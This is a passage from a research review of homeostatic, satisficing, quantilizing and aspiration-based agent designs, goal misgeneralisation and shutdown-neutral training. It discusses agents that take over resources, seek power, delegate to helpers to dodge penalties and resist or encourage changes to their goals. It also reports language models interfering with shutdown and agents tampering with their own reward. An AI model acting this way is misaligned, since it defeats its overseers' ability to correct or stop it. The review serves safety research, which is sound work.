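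The penalty needed to deter a takeover rises if the agent earns the reward repeatedly. With one reward a day and a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the usual route is worth 99 and the takeover 99.9, so a one-time penalty of 0.02 is no longer enough. The designer would have to impose a penalty for each day the takeover lasts, or a much larger one at the start. Squared penalties for shortfalls also strengthen the incentive to take over, since running down from 10 to 0 gives the agent a penalty of 100. Reducing the risk of such a shortfall from 1% to 0.1% is worth 0.9 on a single day.

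A more general result suggests that agents with limited goals may still seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of Pac-Man, who can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Across the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, death is best in two and survival in four. Similarly, if an agent only needs an acceptable outcome and exactly one of the three is acceptable, it has to survive in two cases out of three.

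Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency doesn't require maximisation. It arises whenever changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices towards the larger set of outcomes in the way their theorem requires. Staying alive and keeping options open usually gives an agent access to more outcomes, so most settings favour it. But the theorem is about the share of possible settings, and designers don't choose settings at random. The result is a reason not to assume that bounded goals are safe, but it doesn't show how often a carefully chosen target would lead to conflict over resources.

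### Satisficers that become maximisers

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold, even if better options exist. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) argues that such an agent may have good reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. A maximiser with the same goal will achieve at least as high an expected score, because it never settles for a worse option. If the satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its threshold, and can easily change its own program, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to succeed.

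A reader of Armstrong's essay gave an example of a satisficer with a reason to rewrite herself as a maximiser. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets her target.

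The example depends on applying the threshold to an average, so Sally should also be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. Another agent might cap the value of each outcome at 9 before taking the average. That gamble would be worth almost nothing to it. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself for the game show, because a tenth paperclip adds no value and it expects 8.5 whether or not it rewrites itself. In response to a similar suggestion, Armstrong said that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

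A homeostatic agent also belongs in this category because it maximises a return with an upper limit. Armstrong's argument about self-modification is therefore weak when applied to it, but the agent can still seek too much certainty. Armstrong imagined a bounded maximiser that keeps recounting the paperclips it has already made.

Delegation is a problem for both kinds of agent. Suppose the penalty of 0.02 that discouraged the forager from taking over the forest applies only to its own actions. If it can build a helper at a penalty of 0.001 and leave the takeover to the helper, its expected reward is 0.998, which is again better than 0.99. The helper might also keep acting after the forager has had enough.

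Pihlakas has replied to a similar objection that an agent with many goals has to consider how a helper would affect all of them. A fortress around the berries, for example, might push several other quantities out of range. This reply works only if the agent's goals cover the damage and count it no matter who caused it. A penalty for the agent's own effort is easier to specify, but the agent can avoid it by delegating.

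### Targets set in the wrong place

A target gives the designer an extra number to get wrong, but small errors in it tend to have small effects. If the healthy level of energy is 10 and the designer sets the target at 12, the agent overeats by 2 units and then stops. An agent that earns a fixed reward for every meal would keep eating.

Large errors in a set point can be worse than having no set point. If the designer sets the energy target at 100 and the agent is at 10, its drive is 90², or 8,100. One more unit of energy reduces the drive to 7,921, which gives a reward of 179. If water has the same weight, the agent would let its water level fall from the set point to 13 units below it to gain that one unit of energy, because the fall adds only 169 to the drive. Squaring the deviations normally helps to balance the goals, but here it makes the faulty goal dominate the others. If the drive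 were the plain distance from the set point, the extra unit of energy would give a reward of only 1.

Pihlakas recognises this danger when a target is impossible to reach. Such a goal always remains the furthest from satisfaction, so it can take all of the agent's attention. He concludes that the agent needs some way to give up on a target. That requires a rule for deciding which goals it may abandon, and his formula does not include one.

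The formula does not protect goals it leaves out. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that this may matter less when an agent has many goals, because satisfying hundreds of them while ruining everything connected with them is harder. This seems plausible for closely connected goals, such as clean water and healthy fish, but gives little reassurance about a harm that leaves all the measured quantities unchanged.

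The way a designer measures a goal also affects how much it influences the agent. Pihlakas warns about splitting one large deviation into many small ones. If a group is 10 units short of a target, the squared penalty is 100. If the designer instead records ten people who are each 1 unit short, the penalties add up to only 10, so the agent has a tenth of the incentive to fix the same total shortage.

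### Changing the target

If a designer discovers a mistake, the agent should let the designer correct it. Pihlakas argues that homeostatic agents are well suited to this because they assume by design that their targets may change, so they have less reason to plan indefinitely into the future. Once they have reached their targets, they also have no strong reason to prevent new ones. But he also lists changing targets among the open problems and says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

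Whether an agent resists a change to its set point depends largely on which set point it uses to judge its future. Suppose its energy is at the set point of 10 and an operator plans to lower the set point to 6. If the agent judges the future by the present set point, it expects to end up 4 units too low, with a drive of 16. It would then accept any penalty below 16 to stop the operator, even though it is satisfied today.

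Suppose instead that the agent uses whichever set point is in force at the time. When the operator changes the set point, drive jumps from 0 to 16. If the reward includes that jump, the agent loses 16 and earns it back on the next step by burning off 4 units. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is −0.16, so the agent has only a slight reason to resist. If the designer excludes the jump because the agent didn't cause it, the agent gains almost 16 from the change and has a reason to encourage operators to keep moving its set point. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist such changes nor to bring them about, but a fairly small detail of the reward can determine which they do.

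Millidge thinks animals show that flexible goals are possible. Simple control loops in the hypothalamus, a small brain region, change what an animal seeks as its needs change, and its behaviour remains coherent. He also suggests how an artificial agent might change its goals without retraining. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of their separate values. An agent that has learned separate values for food and water can therefore combine them with new weights as soon as it becomes thirsty. Those values describe the policy the agent was following when it learned them, so choosing the action with the highest combined value can improve on that policy but may not be optimal.

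This makes it more plausible that an outside system could change an agent's goals, but the agent may still object. People seldom fight their own hunger loops, but they also have few ways to alter them. Millidge acknowledges that many people would probably remove these loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building tolerance. An artificial agent that can edit its own program might have that option.

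### Quantilizers

Some researchers avoid these problems by changing how the agent chooses instead of what it values. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions its designer trusts, such as those a person would likely take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

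This limits how often the agent does something unusual. Suppose a person would choose some disastrous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the agent's faulty utility function ranks that action first. A maximiser would choose it every time. An agent that samples from the top 10% would choose it once in 100, and one that samples from the top 1% would choose it once in 10. In general, if q is the fraction the agent samples from, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Taylor used this to show that the expected cost of relying on the agent is at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on the trusted distribution.

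Quantilizing also gives an answer to Armstrong's point that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to pass a threshold. People rarely build one during ordinary tasks, and if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution, it stays fairly rare in the quantilizer's choices.

The protection weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three specific steps in a row, each with probability 1 in 100 under the trusted distribution. A person would cause it once in a million attempts. An agent that picks from the top 10% separately at each step could cause it once in 1,000. Choosing among complete plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

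*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how a designer could estimate its expected harm. Sampling from a smaller top fraction will often seem to improve performance until it causes a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. Maximisers are rare in the trusted distribution, which offers some protection against building them but doesn't ensure that a new agent will be a quantilizer.

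Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the method offers the best guarantee. He divided an agent's true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and averages no worse than −k in human demonstrations, then

expected performance ≥ expected stated reward − k/q

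For example, if k = 0.5 and the agent samples from the top 10%, the hidden loss could average as much as 5, compared with at most 0.5 if the agent imitates the demonstrations. Quantilizing therefore gives a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the stated reward by more than 4.5.

If the hidden part can also include unlimited benefits, the guarantee no longer holds, because the demonstrations might combine large hidden losses with equally large hidden gains, and the agent could reproduce the losses without the gains. Only imitation then keeps its guarantee. In a companion essay, *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that allowing for unlimited benefits is more realistic for fully autonomous agents, whose actions may have very good or very bad distant consequences. He considers the question open for narrower tasks.

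He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. Agents trained to maximise these rewards exploited all three. In the first task, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being further to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards, so it leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

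Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations had better true performance than these agents on all three tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and copied it imperfectly, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theorems. The results support keeping an agent close to human behaviour, but they are only weak evidence for selecting the highest-scoring part of that behaviour.

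### Aspiration-based agents

The designer of an aspiration-based agent states which expected results are acceptable, and the agent aims for one of them. This doesn't require a trusted distribution. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) allows several measurements without combining them into a single score. For example, a shopper might ask for ten apples or oranges in total, at no more than one euro each.

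The agent works backwards through a model of its environment to find which expected totals it can still reach from each state. At every step it selects a few candidate actions and gives each a target that remains reachable after that action. It then chooses randomly among them, with probabilities that keep the overall expectation within the acceptable set. After observing the result, it adjusts its target for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues make this practical by approximating the reachable totals with simple shapes built from a few reference policies. With two measurements, for instance, they use triangles whose corners come from three policies.

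If the target is within the approximated range and the model is correct, the agent will meet its target in expectation, but an individual outcome can still be far from it. Suppose a forager wants 5 berries and can choose between a path that yields 3 and one that yields 9. If it takes the 3-berry path two thirds of the time and the other path the rest of the time, it averages 5 berries but never comes home with 5. This could be disastrous for larger goals. An agent asked to restore a particular global temperature could reach the right average by randomising between an ice age and extreme warming.

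Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom left by the target to favour more cautious actions. A maximiser usually has very few best policies, whereas many policies can reach a moderate target. Finding a good rule for choosing among them is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can pick at most 6 per day. If it always picks as few as it can while still being able to reach the target, it will pick nothing for four days, 2 apples on the fifth, and 6 on each of the last two. This rule minimises each day's harvest without accounting for the larger harvests that will be needed later.

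The guarantee also requires a finite, fully observable environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in the state can ensure that states never repeat in a task with a deadline, but an accurate model of the world outside a simulation is much harder to obtain. Even with such a model, the target limits only expected totals, so an agent could meet it by building a maximiser unless the designer also measures and restricts that possibility.

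Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents have the limit built into their rule for choosing actions. Homeostatic agents have it in their reward and must learn to respect it during training, so goal misgeneralisation can still produce an agent whose learned goal has no ceiling.

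## Simulated agents with changing drives: what they learn and what transfers

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designer rewards the right thing. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles that are deadly to touch. The only reward is a fixed positive one for reaching the coin.

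In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going to the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

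Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent running right will hit some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of training. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small gap may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and kept moving past it.

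Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to satiation. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned reward only for the chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Capping the reward for chests might not stop this hoarding, because the agent had learned to pursue keys.

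The CoinRun agents also had two different wrong goals, one in the policy and another in the value estimates that guided its training. The estimates were highest just before the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through that wall, the policy kept moving it right in all 114 cases, past the point of highest estimated value. Changing an agent's value estimates may therefore not change what it does.

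### What reduces the failure

More varied training levels help, but some tasks need more variety than others. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

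*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective, from maximising average reward to minimising the worst regret in any level. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin away from the end. A policy that always runs right fails only in that level, so it averages 0.999. A policy that looks for the coin, but fails 1% of the time in every level, averages 0.99. Maximising the average therefore favours running right. But running right has a regret of 1 in the unusual level, while looking for the coin has a regret of 0.01 in every level, so minimising the worst regret favours looking for the coin.

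The paper proves that an approximately optimal policy can misgeneralise under the first objective but not under the second. In simulated grid worlds, the usual method of training on randomly varied levels led to misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory. Regret-based training leaves the reward for the coin unchanged, so a designer could combine it with either a fixed or a homeostatic reward.

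Changing drives also add variety to training, but they vary the agent's needs rather than its surroundings. Suppose the coin is food and the agent earns a homeostatic reward for eating it. The agent can learn to go to the food when hungry, or to go right when hungry. Both goals fit every training level equally well because the food is always on the right. The designer still has to move the food to distinguish them.

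### Agents that keep themselves in balance

Simulations of agents with drives mostly test whether an agent can meet needs its designer specified, in the kind of environment it trained in. In an early example, Konidaris and Barto's *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006), each drive had a satisfaction level between 0 and 1, so different needs could be compared. Laurencon and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of these levels, with a constant penalty on each move for every need the robot was not then satisfying. Konidaris and Barto present their experiment as an illustration of the framework's benefits, so it is better evidence that the design can work than that it outperforms a fixed reward.

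Laurencon and colleagues later objected that an agent should discover its own priorities instead of receiving them from outside. The objection seems only partly fair, since Konidaris and Barto included a mechanism that adapted the robot's priorities during its lifetime.

A designer also has to decide how much the agent should learn about combinations of needs. Moerland and colleagues describe two options. The agent can learn action values that depend on every internal level, or it can learn separate values for each need and use those for the currently dominant one. The second option avoids the multiplication of states described earlier, but a hungry agent then behaves the same way whether it is slightly thirsty or almost as thirsty as it is hungry.

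Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) found that the way reward depended on need strongly affected how well their agent's cycles of behaviour adapted and how stable its physiology remained.

Laurencon and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent in a square with two hidden resources. The agent's internal set points for these resources were 1 and 2, and it started short of both. It could walk, run, consume a resource or sleep, and moving made it tired. It began with no model of its body or surroundings, so it trained one neural network to predict how its state would change and another to estimate its future drive.

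After 6,000 steps, the agent was only beginning to keep the first resource near its set point. By 8,000 steps, it was also approaching the set point for the second. By 14,000 steps, its behaviour had stabilised, and it walked straight to the resources when its internal levels fell.

But the resources never moved, and the experiment had no fixed-reward agent for comparison. Because the resources were hidden, the agent had to learn where they were, much as the CoinRun agents learned to go right. If someone had moved them after training, the agent would presumably have gone to the old locations first.

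A 2021 study by Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues is more directly relevant to fixed rewards because it compared reward definitions. Laurencon and colleagues report that, in this study, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is unsurprising, since a fixed reward gives the agent no reason to stop capturing food. The result is evidence that homeostatic rewards lead to more stable behaviour, but the study did not test what goals the agents would pursue in a new setting.

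### Sharing another agent's drive

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* tested whether agents with drives would look after one another. In the simplest task, only one of two agents, the possessor, has access to food. At each step, it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy becomes low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

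The researchers compared four kinds of possessor, the agent that could pass food to its partner. The first responded only to its own drive. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third could not see it, but had half of the partner's drive added to its own. The fourth had both the information and the added drive. Over 20 training runs of each kind, only the possessors with the added drive learned to keep both agents going for long. Of these, the ones that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often, while the ones that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

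A one-step calculation shows why seeing the partner's hunger was not enough to make an agent share. In this task, an agent's drive is about 2.94 higher when its energy is low than when it is high. If the possessor has high energy and passes its food on, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.29. If half of the partner's drive is added to its own, feeding a hungry partner also gains it 1.47, so sharing is better. Without the added drive, sharing brings only the loss, and letting the partner starve loses no reward because the reward formula has no penalty for the end of an episode. Seeing the partner's energy becomes useful once the drives are linked, because feeding a partner that already has high energy gains the possessor only 0.15, less than the expected loss.

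The pattern held when the agent with the food had to carry it along a corridor, and when both agents could move in an open field. In one open-field example, an agent fetched food for a partner that had become too weak to move.

The researchers then removed the possessor's direct access to its partner's energy. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, like a facial expression. The possessor learned to estimate energy from its own display and applied this to its partner's. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the possessor used the estimate of its partner's energy both as information and as part of its drive. They survived for about 340 when it used the estimate only as information. When an untrained interpreter supplied the estimate for both uses, they survived for about 1,200, with wide uncertainty.

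These possessors helped because the designers had included the partner's drive in the reward. The interpreter worked because both agents produced their displays the same way, and the experiments did not test partners that produced them differently.

### Values that go out of date

When an agent's needs change, the values it has learned can become outdated, a problem that agents with fixed rewards avoid. Suppose an agent learns while hungry that a certain path is worth 9 because it leads to berries. Once the agent is full, the berries are worth little, but the stored value stays at 9 until new experience corrects it. Including hunger in the state solves this in principle, but the agent then has to learn how the path's value depends on hunger. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that the main obstacle to controlling agents with homeostatic loops is the lack of algorithms that can revalue their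 goals immediately when needs change.

Millidge, Walton and Bogacz (2022), in *Reward Bases*, avoid this problem with separate values for food and water, the approach mentioned earlier for changing an agent's goals without retraining. The agent keeps two estimates for every state. After each step, it moves them towards

food received + γ × food value of the next state

water received + γ × water value of the next state

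It then adds the two values together, using weights that reflect its present needs:

total value = hunger × food value + thirst × water value

The table gives an example with two paths. The agent has learned the food and water values in the first two columns, and the remaining columns follow from the weights.

| Path | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry (hunger 1, thirst 0.2) | Total when thirsty (hunger 0.1, thirst 1) | Total when overfed and thirsty (hunger −0.5, thirst 1) |
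|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the berries | 9 | 1 | 9.2 | 1.9 | −3.5 |
| To the stream | 2 | 7 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 6 |

The hungry agent takes the path to the berries. As soon as it is full and thirsty, it switches to the stream without any further learning. An agent that had stored only the totals from when it was hungry, 9.2 for the berries and 3.4 for the stream, would keep going to the berries. If each trip closed a tenth of the remaining gap between the stored total for the berries and the new one, 1.9, it would need 16 trips before it switched to the stream.

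This works only for components the agent has already learned about. If it has never kept a separate value for salt, it has nothing to re-weight when it first runs short of salt. If it has kept one but has never found salt, that value is zero everywhere, and changing the weight leaves it at zero. The salt appetite experiments in a later section provide evidence on whether animals have the same limitation.

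The learned values also depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. Suppose another path leads to a clearing with berries on one side and a spring on the other. If the agent was always hungry when it went there and always turned towards the berries, it will have learned a water value of zero for that path. When it becomes thirsty, this value will give it no reason to return, even though the clearing has water.

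A further difficulty is that the agent's needs change as it satisfies them. Millidge, Song and colleagues, in *Reward Bases*, a later paper on the method, weight the learned values by the agent's current needs. Suppose drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the agent is d units short and eats k units, its reward is

d² − (d − k)² = 2dk − k²

The agent could therefore learn one value for the amount it eats and another for the square of that amount, and weight them by 2d and −1. This lets it adjust immediately to being hungry or full. If it is 6 units short (d = 6), it correctly calculates a reward of 27 for a meal of 3. But if it expects three such meals, it values them at 81 before discounting, because it applies its present hunger to all of them and does not anticipate becoming full. The meals would actually earn 27, 9 and −9, a total of 27.

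Re-weighting also does not correct a wrong association. If an agent has attached its food value to the right-hand end of a level, it will go there when hungry whether or not there is any food. As the CoinRun agents showed, a policy can keep directing an agent toward a goal that the agent's value estimates do not support, so re-weighting those values has an immediate effect only if the agent uses them to choose actions.

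### One learner or several

A designer can go further and give each need its own learner. Dulberg and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single learner in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Both agents had to keep several internal quantities in balance. In the modular agent, each part learned to serve one need, and the parts competed for control of its actions. The single-learner agent learned to maximise one score for how well it balanced all its needs. The modular agents were much better at staying in balance, in both fixed and changing environments.

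The title credits the arrangement with better exploration, which makes sense. An agent that has found a good berry patch might otherwise stay near it, but a learner that handles only water will keep drawing it elsewhere. In a 2024 simulation by Laurencon and colleagues, a single learner managed two needs in a simple setting, so separate learners probably help more when there are more needs to balance or the environment changes.

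Using a separate learner for each need requires a reward that splits into one part per need. The reward splits this way if the drive is the squared distance, which is a sum with one term for each need. If the drive is the ordinary distance, the reward for eating also depends on the other needs. An agent with a food deficit of 3 and no other need earns 3 by eating its fill. If it also has a water deficit of 4, the same food earns it only 1, because the distance falls from 5 to 4. A learner that observed only the food deficit could not predict which reward it would get.

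The designer also has to decide how the agent chooses when its learners favor different actions. Suppose the berry patch is worth 10 to the food learner and 0 to the water learner, the stream is worth 0 to the food learner and 10 to the water learner, and a marsh is worth 7 to each. Adding the values sends the agent to the marsh, which totals 14 against 10 for each of the others. Giving control to the learner with the highest single value sends the agent to the berries or the stream, even though the marsh would serve both needs.

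As with the other homeostatic simulations, success here means keeping the specified quantities in balance. An agent can adapt well to a changed environment by learning new values after the change, as the modular agents had to do. This is different from having learned the intended goal before the change. A CoinRun agent that resumed training with randomly placed coins might also learn to collect them, but its earlier behaviour would still have been goal misgeneralisation.

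### A reward that falls when the agent repeats a choice

Some researchers use a changing reward to influence how an agent responds to shutdown. An agent that can earn more reward by running longer may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) set out to train agents that have preferences only between complete runs, or trajectories, of the same length. Their training reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), falls when the agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. DReST is therefore a kind of satiating reward, but it depends on how often the agent has chosen a given run length, not on how much food it has eaten.

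In a simplified version, the agent plays ten rounds and can make each one short or long. A well-played round of either length earns 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier round of the same length. Always choosing long rounds earns about 6.5 in total, while playing five of each earns about 8.2. An agent that cannot remember its earlier choices can earn about 8.0 on average by tossing a fair coin before each round. It still has to play well, because poor play reduces its reward at either length.

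*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the formula for how neutral an agent is between lengths. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it chooses each length, then

neutrality = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the same length 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The researchers separately measure usefulness, which is how well the agent pursues its goal given the length of the run.

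Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied DReST to reinforcement learning agents and to two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents remained neutral and useful in situations they had not met in training. In the tasks tested, the reinforcement learning agents were also more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, another policy-gradient method.

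The language models also faced a new kind of choice, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training cut the average probability of doing so by about half. Qwen's average dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

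This is good evidence that a reward which falls with repetition can affect choices in a setting unlike the training tasks. However, the remaining probabilities are substantial. A model with a 0.30 chance of interfering on each of five independent occasions would have a 0.83 chance of interfering at least once. The experiment also tested a preference that the reward had directly targeted, so it doesn't show that such a reward would correct other learned goals, since a CoinRun agent could be neutral about how long the game lasted and still run past the coin.

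### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained some agents with fixed rewards and others with homeostatic rewards on the same levels, moved the rewarded object, and then compared the goals the agents pursue. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence on whether homeostatic rewards lead agents to learn better goals or make no difference.

CoinRun would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could replace the coin with food, give every agent an energy level that it can observe, and reward some agents for each meal and others for falls in drive. They would then move the food and measure how much more often each agent reached it than an agent that ignored food. The first tests should use energy levels that were common in training. Otherwise, an agent might miss the food because its energy level was unfamiliar rather than because it was pursuing the wrong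 goal.

Both groups would also need the same training levels. A homeostatic task usually requires an agent to return to food many times, and if new food appears in different places, the agent's training is more varied. Randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, so the effect of a little extra variety could easily be mistaken for a benefit of the homeostatic reward.

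If the food is always at the right-hand end during training, both kinds of agent will most likely learn to go there. The homeostatic agent might have one advantage, because its energy level would show that it was still hungry when it arrived and found nothing to eat. An agent with memory could learn to keep searching, but it would never have had to in training, where reaching the end always meant finding food. Training on levels with missing food could teach it to keep searching, but might teach the same behavior to a fixed-reward agent that could see its energy level or its score.

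A visible energy gauge could also distract the agent. In the experiment with keys and chests, the collected keys appeared in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them.

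## A test of whether a capped reward resists tampering

Under a homeostatic reward, an agent that resets its own needs can never gain more than the drive it started with. Metoyer found that this cap was not enough to keep agents at their task. When agents had a free action that reset their needs, 2 of 80 training runs solved the main task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. Yet solving the task earned more reward than ignoring it on every layout that Metoyer checked, so the agents failed to learn the more rewarding behaviour.

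### Two tasks and three needs

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. It sees only a patch of seven by seven squares. If it succeeds at step t and the time limit is T, it earns

task reward = 1 − 0.9 × t/T

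A quick solution is therefore worth almost 1, and an episode without a solution earns nothing.

The agent has three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, which start each episode at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. Each view that is new in that episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up sets the need to grasp to zero, and opening a door sets the need to open to zero. The agent's drive is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the reward for relief is the fall in drive. At the start, picking up the key earns a reward of 0.25, and a new view earns about 0.09. The agents observed their needs and trained with PPO on the task reward plus the reward for relief.

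One of the seven actions, "done", normally does nothing, but in the tampering runs it reset all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earned the full 0.75. Later uses earned back only what the agent had lost while its needs regrew.

For comparison, Metoyer trained some agents with the same needs but no working reset, and others with the task reward alone. Most settings had 20 runs from different random starting points, each lasting 2 million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. Before each of the last three rounds of experiments, Metoyer wrote down predictions, plausible ranges and statistical tests, and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Readers can check the released file against the fingerprint, but they must rely on Metoyer's account of when the file was written.

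### What the reset action did

The table gives the number of solved runs out of 20. Agents with the task reward alone have no needs, so their DoorKey results are the same at both growth rates.

| Task and growth of needs per step | Advantage normalisation | Task reward alone | Needs without reset | Needs with free reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
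| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With slowly growing needs and no reset, the reward for relief clearly helped in DoorKey. With the reset added, the same reward was worse than none, as only 1 run succeeded, compared with 11 without the reward. The damage in KeyCorridor was larger than Metoyer had expected, as no runs succeeded and the prediction was 6. Without normalisation, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey, so those rows cannot show whether a reward the agent can tamper with is worse than none.

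### Why the reward still favoured solving

If the agent doesn't solve the task in an episode, it earns no task reward, and the cap on relief applies whether or not it tampers. Its total return for that episode is therefore at most 0.75.

Solving the task earns more. The median shortest solution in DoorKey takes 17 steps, which gives a task reward of 0.976, or about 0.83 after discounting at γ = 0.99. If the agent also presses "done" on its first step, the total is about 1.58, minus a little for needs that regrow before it solves the task.

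Metoyer found the shortest solutions for 200 layouts of each task and replayed them with the real reward. At the growth rates where agents could tamper, every layout had a route that solved the task and earned at least 1.462, nearly twice the cap. The best of these routes included one or two resets, the first at the start. A good agent would therefore tamper briefly and then complete the task.

The check was less clear-cut at the fastest growth rate, 1/20, where no agents trained with a reset. Needs grew so quickly that the shortest route earned at most 0.75 on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the worst layout to 0.966.

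Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, and they assume that the agent can see the whole grid. The agents' limited view probably doesn't explain the failure, because agents without a working reset solved DoorKey with the same view. The tampering agents could have followed the same policies by never pressing "done".

The result also shows the limits of potential-based shaping, which a homeostatic reward closely resembles. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted other internal rewards into this kind of shaping, which kept agents from settling on a worse policy in tests that included DoorKey. But a reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still make it harder to learn, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out, and Metoyer's reset is an extreme case of this.

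### Did the agents learn to tamper?

It would be too strong to say that they did, because most of them were still acting almost at random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is ln 7, or 1.946. In the four DoorKey settings with a reset, the median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94, equivalent to choosing evenly among 6.3 to 6.9 actions. At the slower growth rate with normalisation on, agents without a reset had a median entropy of 0.067, so they nearly always had one clear choice.

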